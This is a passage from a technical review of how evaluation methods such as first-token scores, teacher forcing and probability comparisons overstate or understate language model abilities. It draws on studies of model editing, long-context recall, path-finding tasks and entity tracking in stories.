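which sets the target's support to exactly T. If the typical support is 10 and a failed question has 7, the edit adds 3 units in the direction u. The edit fails if the original competitor still has a higher logit afterwards, either because it was far ahead or because its direction is close to u and it rises too.

The program applies the edit only at the first step of the answer, where it also blocks tokens without a letter or digit. The model then continues by ordinary greedy decoding. A generated answer passes if it contains any accepted answer as whole words.

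| Model | Failures | First token correct after edit | Full answer correct after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 358 | 84.6% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 423 | 82.7% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 383 | 82.8% | 33.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 399 | 92.5% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 409 | 90.5% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 426 | 89.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 403 | 89.8% | 33.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 369 | 87.0% | 33.9% |

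A random edit of the same size put the target first in at most 0.6% of failures, so the direction of the edit matters. Ruscio and Thompson checked only the logits for this control and did not generate answers.

Their control for full answers used five Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Blocking the same tokens at the first step, without any edit, gave a correct full answer on 1.5 to 5.0% of failures, compared with 20.7 to 37.1% with the edit, so blocking accounts for little of the improvement.

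A second edit, which also set the competitor's support to the level typical of successes, raised first-token accuracy on the eight main models' failures to between 85 and 97%. Full-answer accuracy stayed between 30.5 and 36.9%, and for Llama-3.1-8B it fell slightly. Most of the remaining errors came after the first token, so a better edit of the first step can't fix them.

### Chosen and forced starts

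Without the edit, the two scores are almost the same on PopQA. Llama-3.1-8B began its answer with the target token on 28.4% of questions and gave a correct full answer on 28.0%. Of the 142 answers that began with the target, 124 (87%) were fully correct. Across the eight models, this share ranged from 76% to 88%.

After the edit, at most 35 to 45% of the corrected first tokens led to a correct full answer. These figures are the last column of the table divided by the one before it. They are upper limits because some correct answers may have begun with a different token.

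When a model ranks the correct first token highest without the edit, it can usually produce the rest of the name too. The edit puts that token first even when the model can't continue correctly. A first-token score can therefore predict full-answer accuracy well on ordinary questions but greatly overstate how well an intervention works.

### Names that begin alike

After the forced token, the model computes a new internal state from the prompt and that token, and the edit does not act on this state. If the model can't retrieve the right name from this state, it generates the continuation to which it assigns the highest probability.

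The first token of a name can often continue into several different names. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) examined 47 types of fact, such as where a person studied. Of the 69 universities in its data, 29 began with the token "University". A model can learn to predict that token for almost anyone without knowing where they studied. Among the names of people's mothers, 61% shared their first token with another name in the set. But this overlap exceeded 25% in only 6 of the 47 types.

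Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, found similar errors without editing anything. They selected wrong answers where the model had given at least 20% of the first-token probability to tokens that could begin an accepted answer. In about 80% of these cases, the model started with one of those tokens but completed it as a wrong answer, for example Adam Levine instead of Adam Smith. Llama-3.1-70B made 610 errors of this kind among 1,659 wrong answers.

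Ruscio and Thompson also flagged wrong answers whose first token begins more than one name. The flag shows that a mix-up was possible, but not that the model named the other person or place. The model can also continue incorrectly after a first token that begins only one name in the set.

### Answers with several correct beginnings

A correct answer may be an alias that begins with a different token from the target, like "timepiece" for "watch" in the box example. Ruscio and Thompson's counts imply that 9 to 19 of each model's failures (2 to 5%) were already correct in full before the edit. The Qwen3 models scored about the same with blocking alone, so those answers were probably correct all along. The edit therefore contributes a few points less than the table suggests.

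Accepting the first token of any listed answer reduces this problem. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-token accuracy from 28.4% to 33.2%, but it also gave credit to more answers that began with an accepted token and ended wrong.

A model can choose the wrong answer when the probability of the right one is split among different spellings. In an example from Yeom and colleagues, the correct answer was St. Basil's Cathedral, and the model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, for a total of 0.49. Greedy decoding picked "Mos", the beginning of "Moscow", because its probability of 0.312 was the highest for any single token. The total may overstate how much the model favored the cathedral, since "C" and "St" can begin many other names. Yeom and colleagues found such splits mostly in small models and base models.

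### Checking where the answer begins

The edit makes sense only if the answer starts at the first generated token. If a model would have written "The book was written by Mary Shelley", forcing it to start with "Mary" removes the introductory words but doesn't correct any mistake about the author.

Base models often wrote such introductions when the prompt had no worked examples, so Ruscio and Thompson added three. They also required that more than 70% of each model's fully correct answers begin with the first token of an accepted answer. The rates were 96.3 to 100% for the eight main models and 94.7 to 100% for the Qwen3 models.

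These rates are more reassuring than the threshold, which would have allowed almost three in ten correct answers to begin some other way. The check also covers only correct answers, so a model could pass even if it put an introductory phrase before its wrong ones.

A separate check revealed a programming error in an earlier version of the study. Models rescale their final state once before computing logits, but the code rescaled it a second time. On 50 test prompts, the top token computed by the code matched Qwen2.5-3B's own only 16% of the time before the correction and 98% after it. Ruscio and Thompson had originally concluded that the edit almost never changed this model's choice, but in the corrected version it put the target first in 90.7% of failures. They also changed the prompts and the selection of questions, so the error may not explain the whole difference. They withdrew their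 earlier claim that models fall into two types, one of which the edit could not repair.

Anyone who computes first-token scores from internal states can catch this kind of error by comparing a few dozen of the reconstructed logits with the model's real output.

### Supplying the first token as a cue

In another paper titled *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, October 2026), the researchers took a simpler approach, writing the first token of the correct answer into the model's reply and letting the model continue. They tested 16 instruction-tuned models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters on about 12,000 English questions from three benchmarks. The main results exclude single-token answers, because the first token would be the whole answer. A separate language model graded the replies.

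The cue corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's wrong answers, and more than 40% for 13 of the 16 models. The largest models did about as well as much smaller ones. The cue also made some correct answers wrong, 5.5% of them for Llama-3.1-8B and 37% for the smallest model.

The benefit depended on the token being right. A random token lowered accuracy by 23 points on average, and in two Llama models a plausible wrong token lowered it by 7 to 15 points. A general opening like the one used to improve letter scores in multiple-choice tests changed accuracy by less than a point.

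Longer cues added less than the first token did. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than the longer cues added in total. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) offers a possible reason. When a model recalls a fact several tokens long, the correct first token ranks highly only in late layers. Later tokens rank highly in much earlier layers because the first one narrows the options.

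In the largest model of each family, 15 to 19% of the errors remained even when the researchers supplied every token of the correct answer. Some of these replies may have been right but misgraded, since the grader tended to be too strict. Others probably continued past the answer, as when Llama-3.1-8B turned the single-token answer "Colorado" into "Colorado River". As with the boxes, the model also has to stop in the right place.

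### How far the two experiments agree

Sok and colleagues emphasize the errors that correcting the first token fixes, while Ruscio and Thompson emphasize the errors that remain. In both experiments, every model still got more than half of the tested failures wrong after the correction.

With the same model, prompt and question, a successful edit and the cue should lead to the same answer. The edit changes the logits of only one step, and only the chosen token carries over to the next step. The model therefore continues as if someone had typed that token into its reply.

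Two models appear in both studies:

| Model | Failures answered correctly after edit | Errors corrected by cue |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.1% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 31.2% | 42.4% |

Part of the difference is that the cue always supplies the correct token, while the edit sometimes fails to select it. Counting only successful edits raises the first column to at most 38% and 35%, which leaves a gap of about 8 to 11 points.

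The questions probably explain some of the rest. Without help, the Llama model correctly answered 19% of the PopQA questions but 52% of those in the cueing study, so it may have known less about the answers it missed on PopQA. Grading matters too. For Llama-3.1-70B, Sok and colleagues report an average accuracy of 48.7% by exact match, while their grader's scores average 66.2%. Some of the errors that Yeom and colleagues counted by text matching may therefore have been correct answers worded differently.

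Ruscio and Thompson kept single-token answers, which should have made full answers easier to repair, so that choice works in the opposite direction. Running the edit and the cue on the same questions, with the same grader, would show whether any real disagreement remains.

### What a successful cue says about stored knowledge

Supplying the correct first token can help a model retrieve a stored fact, but it can also make a correct guess more likely. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might still guess "Paris" after hearing that the name starts with P. So a corrected answer doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact.

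To separate remembering from guessing, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as a city. The model answered each question twice, once starting from the correct answer's first token and once from the first token of the partner question's answer. They compared cases where the model had given the two tokens similar probabilities and neither was among its top candidates. Either token usually changed the answer. But four models continued with less uncertainty after the correct token on 60 to 67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If the models recognized the correct token on some questions and the result was random on the rest, they recognized it on 20 to 33% of questions. The correct token therefore does more than narrow the options, but the evidence for recognition is modest.

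Sok and colleagues also let two Llama models reason through each question 16 times and counted a success if any attempt was right. The cue corrected about 60% of the errors that reasoning could fix. It corrected 27% of the other errors for the 8B model and 34% for the 70B model. The researchers treat success after reasoning as a sign that the model had stored the fact, a criterion for which they cite *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026).

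Calderon and colleagues use a stricter test, in which a model must supply the fact when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, and more than half of its gradable responses must be right. They exclude reasoning from this test because a model can use it to work out a fact it has not stored, or to make an educated guess. One success in 16 attempts shows that the model can produce the answer, but not that it remembered it.

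There is better evidence that models store facts they fail to produce. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had, by their test, stored 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts but could not reliably recall 25 to 33% without reasoning. Ruscio and Thompson also found 18 to 45 cases per model where one prompt format produced the correct answer and another failed at the first token. Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain those failures, because the question was the same in both formats.

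A model may be able to complete an answer from the correct start but unable to find that start itself. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B generate an answer starting with each of the 26 letters and 10 digits. At least one answer was correct on 64.2% of questions, but choosing the one to which the model assigned the highest probability gave an accuracy of only 52.2%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary greedy decoding.

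## Scores that supply the correct answer as they go: edited facts and long-context retrieval

Sok and colleagues supplied one correct token and then let the model generate the rest. Teacher forcing supplies every correct token, so the score covers the whole answer, but the model never has to continue from its own mistake.

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* gives the example question "Where does Watts Humphrey work?" The reference answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". The invented predictions below illustrate the two procedures, assuming that each word is one token and that the model wrongly favors Stanford.

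| Step | Text supplied by teacher forcing | Prediction | Text the model has written itself | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Stanford | – | Stanford |
| 2 | Massachusetts | Institute | Stanford | University |
| 3 | Massachusetts Institute | of | Stanford University | in |
| 4 | Massachusetts Institute of | Technology | Stanford University in | California |

Teacher-forced accuracy is 75%, although the model would have generated an answer with no correct tokens. The three correct predictions required only knowledge of what usually follows "Massachusetts", not of Watts Humphrey.

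Averaging over tokens can inflate a score even without this help. If the model had written "Illinois Institute of Technology" unaided, it would still have matched the reference on three of four tokens, while a score for the whole answer would have given it zero.

### Points for facts the model gets wrong

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* reports a test of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a standard set of factual questions for research on model editing. A second model judged that Llama's own replies agreed with the reference on about a third of the questions. Teacher-forced accuracy was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the others, so it hardly separated the facts Llama got right from the ones it got wrong.

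Requiring every token to rank first didn't help much either. Of the questions Llama had answered correctly, only 0.5% passed, because its wording rarely matched the reference string. A model that replies "MIT" fails this test too.

A teacher-forced score of 40% may therefore mean that a model knows none of the answers. To interpret such a score, an evaluator needs to know what the same model scores without access to the fact in question.

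### What the older editing tests left out

Model editing changes a single fact in a model without retraining it from scratch. Some methods rewrite a small part of the weights, and others attach a memory that holds the new answers. *The Mirage of Model Editing*, by Yang and colleagues, identifies four features of the older tests that made these methods look better than they were:

- The test question was identical to the question used for the edit, with no instructions around it.
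- The evaluator used teacher forcing.
- The output ended at the length of the reference answer.
- The score was the share of matching tokens.

Yang and colleagues ran controlled comparisons on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 questions from their own benchmark, QAEdit. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. Their results can be arranged in rows that move from the older test to a realistic one, with one change per row. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT rewrite weights in layers that seem to store the fact, and GRACE and WISE use added memories.

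| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older test | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| … with task instructions added | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
| … and the model continuing from its own tokens | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| … and a second model judging the answers | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| … and the model deciding when to stop | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

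Replacing teacher forcing with free generation lowers accuracy by 8 points for ROME, 12 for MEMIT, 14 for FT-M, 25 for WISE and 38 for GRACE. The average drop is 19 points, out of a total fall of 63. Letting the model stop by itself lowers accuracy by another 20 points.

GRACE's drop from 0.412 to 0.036 is probably weak evidence about compounding errors. GRACE looks up its stored answers by their similarity to the question, and the added instructions seem to have prevented most of the matches. Its remaining accuracy under teacher forcing is close to the 38% that an unedited Llama model got on facts it answered wrongly. The comparison is loose because the questions differ, but an edit with no effect would produce roughly this pattern.

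How much of the drop is due to teacher forcing also depends on the prompt. With the bare question, replacing teacher forcing with free generation lowers the score by only 4 points on average, and not at all for FT-M, because the model reproduces the new answer almost perfectly when prompted with the exact question from the edit. Letting the model end its own answer then lowers the score by 61 points, and FT-M falls from 1.000 to 0.202.

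Teacher forcing usually hides this second loss too, because scoring stops at the end of the reference answer. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the physics Nobel Prize, then repeated the name over and over. A reader could still use that answer. In another example, on the first woman nominated to India's upper house of parliament, the target answer "Mary Kom" turned into a sentence about an Olympic boxer that no longer answered the question.

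The older test also ranked the methods in the wrong order. On Llama-2-7B-chat with ZsRE questions, WISE scored 0.999 and ROME 0.964 under the older test, but WISE scored 0.139 and ROME 0.741 under the realistic one.

These results are all for a single edit. When Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits in succession, success in the realistic test averaged 9.3% across methods and models. The older test gave averages between 37% and 49% for the same edited models.

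### How editing papers from 2026 keep score

Some later papers report both kinds of score. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested three editing methods, with the unedited model as a baseline. Jung and colleagues compared their method, GLIME, with six others, applying edits one after another and testing the model at the end. The table gives success on the edited questions, in percent.

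| Test | Method | Teacher-forced | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none (unedited) | 45.7 | 18.1 |
| | AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 |
| | RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 |
| | UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 |
| Jung and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 91.2 | 60.4 |
| | GLIME | 93.7 | 83.0 |
| Jung and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 98.6 | 20.1 |
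| | GLIME | 95.8 | 77.2 |

On Qwen, AlphaEdit scores 3 points higher than GLIME under teacher forcing but 57 points lower in free generation. Jung and colleagues have an interest in GLIME's success, but the same edited models produced both sets of scores, so the choice of score matters more here than the choice of rival methods.

Gu and colleagues call both of their measures exact match. If the first required every token to be right, the two columns would agree under greedy decoding. They differ, so either the first column must include partial credit or the two tests must use different prompts or stopping points.

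Free generation sometimes scores higher than teacher forcing. When Jung and colleagues reworded the edited questions, GLIME on Qwen scored 71.6% under teacher forcing and 81.2% in free generation. This is probably because the model began with words other than the answer, as in "She is a citizen of France", and a string search still finds the answer there.

Other 2026 papers solve only part of the problem. *HoReN* (2026) uses free greedy decoding, but stops the output at the reference's length and counts matching tokens. This rule gives "Illinois Institute of Technology" its 75% and ignores anything the model would have written after that. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) counts a direct edit as a success if the new answer is more probable than the old one. An edit that gives the new answer a probability of 0.02 and the old one 0.01 passes, though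 the model will very likely write neither. For questions that combine several facts, the same paper has the model write a reply, which a second model grades.

An edited model that writes the correct answer may still fail when the question takes another format. Gu and colleagues asked edited models to choose between the old answer, the new answer and "uncertain". In one case the model wrote the new answer, "DC Universe", when asked directly, but picked the old one, "New Gods", from the list. The models chose the new answer much less often than one would expect from the usual scores, and Gu and colleagues conclude that the edits had not really overwritten the stored facts. They may be right, but a simpler explanation also fits. Edits are sensitive to the prompt, as the added instructions showed, and a list of options is a very different prompt that also shows the model the old answer.

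### Finding a number in a long text

Teacher-forced scores are also common in research on memory within a single text. A standard language model keeps a separate record of every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the text. Linear attention instead folds each token into a table of fixed size,

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

where vₜ is the information to keep and kₜ is the key for finding it again. Newer versions also erase old entries as they go. This keeps the cost per token constant, but the table may lose or blur details.

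Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained models of about 340 million parameters to test how much such a table can hold. In one test, the models read a passage and then had to reproduce it under teacher forcing. Because a model can guess some words from the correct text before them, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated the test without showing the passage first, a baseline that most editing tests lack. With the passage, a linear model called DeltaNet correctly predicted 56% of the tokens in a copy of 2,048 tokens, and a standard model predicted 95%. Without the passage, DeltaNet still got about 50%.

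In another set of tests, the models had to find one item hidden in a long text. The item was either a number or a UUID, a 36-character identifier made of random digits and letters. The next table gives results, in percentages, for Kimi Delta Attention, another linear design, in a version that Lindqvist and Orvieto trained with extra recall practice throughout. The "exact wording" prompt repeats the words that come before the item in the text.

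| Item | Context | Written, standard prompt | Written, colon added | Written, exact wording | Teacher-forced, colon added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 2K tokens | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Number | 4K | 40 | 62 | 99 | 95 |
| Number | 8K | 97 | 97 | 90 | 100 |
| UUID | 2K | 85 | 87 | 89 | 100 |
| UUID | 4K | 12 | 18 | 57 | 96 |
| UUID | 8K | 4 | 7 | 7 | 92 |

Lindqvist and Orvieto compare the standard-prompt results for numbers (99%, 40% and 97%) with teacher-forced accuracies of 100%, 95% and 100%. The gap at 4K is 55 points, but the two scores use different prompts. When both prompts include the colon, the gap is 33 points, so the colon accounts for the other 22. With the exact wording, the model wrote the number correctly 99% of the time, so its memory still held the number at 4K, but the model failed to retrieve it with the other prompts.

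A 5% error rate per token could produce the remaining gap where the score is 62%, but not where it is 40%. Numbers in this kind of test usually have seven digits. If each digit is one token and a space comes first, the answer has eight tokens, and independent errors would leave 0.95⁸, or 66%, of answers intact, which is near the 62% observed. Even if the errors aren't independent, a 5% rate over eight tokens averages 0.4 errors per answer, so at least 60% of answers must be fully correct. Only the change of prompt can take the score below that. Compounding also can't explain why 4K is worse than 8K, because the number isn't any longer at 4K than at 8K. There was only one model of this kind, so the dip may be a quirk of one training run.

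The 62% is close to the lower limit of 60%, which means that most failed answers contained just one wrong token. Gated DeltaNet, a different linear model, shows the same pattern more clearly. After extra recall practice late in training, and with the colon in both cases, it had a teacher-forced accuracy of 88% on numbers at 4K but wrote only 4% of them correctly. If errors were independent across the eight tokens, 36% of the answers would have been correct. If instead 96% of the answers had exactly one wrong token, teacher-forced accuracy would be 1 − 0.96/8, or 88%.

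So the model probably made one mistake in almost every answer. The mistake was most likely in the first token, since changing the last few words of the prompt to the exact wording raised the written score from 4% to 88%. Measuring first-token accuracy under the colon prompt would confirm this or rule it out. If the first token was the problem, its accuracy would be near 4%, and the score that takes the least compute would have revealed a failure that the average over all tokens hid.

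The UUID results fit the ordinary account of compounding errors better. If a UUID takes 30 tokens, per-token accuracies of 96% and 92% would make 29% and 8% of answers fully correct, compared with the 18% and 7% observed with the colon. Even the 100% per-token accuracy at 2K is compatible with a written score of 87%, because 99.5% rounds to 100% and 0.995³⁰ is 0.86.

### Two wrong tokens at the start of a text

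*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) located the errors directly. It studied a technique that tries to pack a whole text into one embedding, the list of numbers a model normally receives for a single token. An optimizer adjusts the embedding until the model, with its weights unchanged, can reproduce the text from it. Earlier work stopped at 99% teacher-forced accuracy and counted the text as recovered.

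Tarasov and colleagues checked this standard on three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. All three reached about 99% accuracy under teacher forcing, but none reproduced more than 0.4% of the tokens with greedy decoding. All three got the second token wrong in every text. The two larger models also got the first token wrong in every text, while the smallest got it wrong in 86% of texts.

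Nearly all the errors were in the first two tokens. Under teacher forcing, they lowered the score by 1%, because the evaluator replaced each wrong token with the correct one before the model predicted the next. Under greedy decoding, the model had to continue from its own wrong tokens and never returned to the correct text.

The position of an error matters as much as the number of errors. One wrong token in a text of 1,568 gives a teacher-forced accuracy of 99.94% wherever it occurs. But when the model generates the text itself, it writes 1,567 tokens correctly if the error comes last and may write none correctly if it comes first.

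In another of their comparisons, with texts of that length, Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.96% of tokens correctly under teacher forcing, or about 0.6 wrong tokens per text on average. Greedy decoding reproduced 40% of the tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 49 points. A spread that wide around 40% is only possible if nearly every text came out either almost perfect or almost entirely wrong, so hardly any text scored near the average.

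Tarasov and colleagues fix this by adding the text one token at a time and continuing only when the model reproduces everything so far without error. When teacher-forced accuracy is 100%, greedy decoding has to produce the same text, and it did. The method modestly reduced the average text length, from 1,568 tokens to 1,438.

The embedding allowed perfect reproduction but still wasn't a usable summary. Tarasov and colleagues placed it in front of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell moderately when they compared the probabilities of the options but collapsed almost completely when the model had to write its answers, so most of the damage didn't show in the probability scores.

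### A path with one real choice

Researchers found the problem at the start of the answer by accident in these cases, but *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a task designed to produce it. Several branches lead out from one starting point, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The prompt lists all the links in random order, then gives the start and the goal, and the model has to write out the path between them.

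Suppose there are two branches, S–A–B–C–D and S–E–F–G–H, and the goal is H. The correct answer is S E F G H. Once the model has written E, it only needs to find the link that begins with E to get F, and the same lookup gives G and H. Choosing E is harder because S links to both A and E, so the model has to trace the path back from H before it writes anything.

Training by teacher forcing makes this choice very hard to learn. The correct E is already in the text when the model predicts F, so the simple lookup fits every later token. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. The cheat leaves little training signal for learning to trace backwards, so the model ends up guessing the branch.

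*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the task with 200,000 training examples per graph. The last column below shows the paper's accuracies for the whole path. The other two columns are calculated for a five-node answer, assuming the model guesses the branch at random and makes no mistakes afterwards.

| Branches | Choice of branch | Teacher-forced average | Whole path |
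|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 84% | 20% |
| 20 | 5% | 81% | 5% |

Going from 2 branches to 20 cuts the share of correct paths by a factor of ten, while the teacher-forced average falls by 9 points, to 81%. The model has learned nothing about choosing a branch, but an evaluator who saw that average might conclude that it had nearly learned the task. Every correct choice of branch leads to a complete answer, so accuracy at that choice equals accuracy on the whole path. In Ruscio and Thompson's experiment on factual questions, by contrast, forcing the right first token still left most answers wrong.

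The answer starts with S, which the model can copy from the prompt, so a score taken at the first token would be close to 100% and would miss the failure too. The evaluator has to score the second token, where the model must choose between answers. "First-token accuracy" is informative about this task only if it means accuracy on the first token that the prompt doesn't give away.

The whole failure happens in one step here, so small errors building up over a long answer can't be the cause. Bachmann and Nagarajan make this point against the common complaint that language models fail because errors compound. People who make that complaint assume the model has learned to predict each next token well, which it has not done on this task. Checking the output and backing up can fix occasional slips, but here the model would have to guess again at the same place.

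Changes to training showed that the models could represent the solution. Bachmann and Nagarajan had some success with training that hides the earlier answer tokens and makes the model predict the whole path at once. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this didn't work consistently, but still counts it as evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure. Thankaraj and colleagues kept ordinary training and changed the data, inserting a few later nodes of the path before the choice of branch. Accuracy on the three graphs in the table rose to 100%, even when the model wrote the path in the usual order. On a longer graph with two branches, accuracy stayed near 50%, but one version of the model reached 91% when it wrote some later nodes before the path.

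## Objects in stories: when written answers understate what a model tracks

In most of the cases so far, the score for written answers was lower and more realistic. But a low written score can mislead if a model follows what happens in a text and fails only to give the answer in the form the test requires. Karolina Drożdż and Micha Heilbron suspect that the boxes task made models look worse at tracking objects than they are. Their August 2026 paper, *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, uses short stories instead.

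### Stories about tidying a room

A program generates the stories from templates, using six names, twelve objects and four containers (a bag, a basket, a box and a drawer). In a simple story, Emma puts a wallet into the bag, moves it to the box, and glances out of the window. The stories have five levels of complexity. At level 1, one object goes into one container, and at level 2 it then moves to another. Level 3 has two objects and three containers, level 4 has three objects whose moves are interleaved, and level 5 has four objects and four containers.

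In the written format, the model completes a sentence such as "The wallet is in the ..." with a single word. Drożdż and Heilbron count a reply as correct if it mentions the right container.

In the probability format, the model writes nothing. The program adds a correct continuation c to the story x, then a wrong one w, and compares their total log-probabilities. The model passes if

Σ log p(cₜ | x, c₁ … cₜ₋₁) > Σ log p(wₜ | x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

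where each sum runs over the tokens of the continuation. In the correct continuation, Emma "picked up the wallet from the box and placed it into the bag". In the wrong one, she takes it from the bag and puts it into the basket.

The researchers also recruited 48 people, who read stories from levels 1 to 4. They had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. They wrote the location in half of the trials and chose between two options in the other half. Dropping anyone who scored below 50% in a format left 41 people for writing and 43 for choosing.

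The models in the table are base and instruction-tuned versions from two open families, Pythia and OLMo 2.

| | Choosing or probability | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| People | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| Pythia 70M, base | 53.5% | at or below chance |
| Pythia 12B, base | 89.6% | at or below chance |
| OLMo 2 1B, base | 88.5% | at or below chance |
| OLMo 2 1B, tuned | 78.0% | 55.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B, tuned | – | 65.6% |
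| OLMo 2 32B, tuned | – | 93.5% |

Pythia matched human accuracy in the probability format at 410 million parameters. Two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, were almost perfect in both formats at every level, while people's written accuracy fell from 87.2% at level 1 to 65.0% at level 4.

The comparison with people is rough. People apparently had to answer from memory, while a model has access to the whole story as it answers. But 44% of the people's stories had only one object, compared with 18% of the models' stories, and excluding the weakest participants raised the human averages.

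Instruction tuning raised OLMo 2's scores on written answers by up to 52.4 points but did not improve its probability scores. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that the base models already track the objects and that tuning helps them express the answer.

### The argument from task demands

This conclusion relies on an idea from child psychology. Babies of six to nine months look toward an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word. A test that required speech would miss what they understand. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands.

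Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the idea to 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose among supplied answers. For word prediction and grammar, they compared asking the model a question with reading its probabilities directly. The first method in each pair, which demands more of the model, usually gave lower scores, and the gap tended to be larger in smaller models. The gap also shrank during the training of one model, OLMo 7B.

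If task demands hide more ability in weaker models, a small model's failure to write the correct answer is poor evidence that it lacks the ability. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had already warned against concluding that a model lacks an ability because it fails prompted questions about language.

The evidence linking the gap to model size is limited. The link was not statistically significant for one of the two kinds of reasoning problem, and the gap stayed roughly flat across the sizes of Pythia, the model family in which Drożdż and Heilbron found human-level tracking at 410 million parameters. Hu and Frank tested only base models, so their results don't show what effect instruction tuning has.

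### Does tuning improve only the expression?

OLMo 2 1B's probability score fell by 10.5 points after tuning. Either tuning made this model worse at tracking, or the score also depends on something besides tracking that tuning changes.

A similar result on another task makes the second explanation plausible. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models prefer a likely event, such as a nanny tutoring a boy, to the reverse. Tuning lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 82% to 73% when the researchers compared the sentences' probabilities, but raised it from 63% to 84% when they asked the model which sentence was more plausible. Tuning can hardly have made the model both better and worse at judging the same events, so at least one score must reflect more than that ability. In most of their other comparisons, tuning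 changed the probability scores little.

Tuning can also change probabilities for reasons unrelated to the task. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gradually applied the weight changes from instruction tuning to an OLMo 2 model. The probability of the model's most likely answer rose from 0.40 to 0.55, even though the task was to spread its answers in stated proportions. A higher probability for one answer doesn't by itself reverse the order of two others, so this effect can explain at most part of the fall on the stories.

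The style of the text may also affect the scores. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested whether models put emphasis on the right word, as in "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" after a question about who received it. In small models, comparing the probabilities of two versions of a sentence worked better than asking the model which was better. In the larger Gemma 4 models, asking worked much better, and the 31B model reached 95.3%. Pasternak suggests that models rarely add emphasis unprompted, which distorts the probabilities of sentences that contain it. When random symbols replaced the capitals and bold type, scores from comparing probabilities fell more than scores from asking. A tuned model may likewise rarely continue plain stories, but nobody has tested whether this explains the fall for OLMo 2.

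A written answer may draw on different information from a probability score, rather than being a less accurate reading of the same information. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found that both methods gave high accuracy. But a model's answers to questions about language predicted its own probabilities no better than one would expect from a nearly identical model.

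Experiments on the boxes task better support the conclusion about expression. Kim and colleagues used worked examples and a forced output format, which made writing an answer much easier. With this setup, instruction tuning improved the Llama 2 models only slightly and had mixed effects on their code-trained versions, as expected if tuning mainly helps with format. Smaller base models gained more, as the task-demands argument predicts, although a real improvement in their tracking would produce the same result.

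Prakash and colleagues found that training Llama-7B on user conversations raised its first-token accuracy by only one point, to 67%. Two versions trained on arithmetic reached 82%, and the researchers traced the gain to better information about the position of the right object. So some kinds of tuning do improve tracking, but that test had no changes to follow. When Kim and colleagues tested one of the arithmetic models on boxes whose contents had changed, it wrote the full correct answer 5.9% of the time, compared with 4.3% for plain Llama.

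OLMo 2's larger models fit the account less well. The 32B base model did worse than the 13B one on the probability format, but after tuning it wrote the right location 93.5% of the time, compared with 65.6% for the 13B model. If tuning only revealed what the probability score had measured, the 13B model should have done at least as well. Drożdż and Heilbron treat the 32B model as an outlier, possibly because its developers changed the training process, so this reversal is weak evidence against the account.

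### What a comparison of two continuations can show

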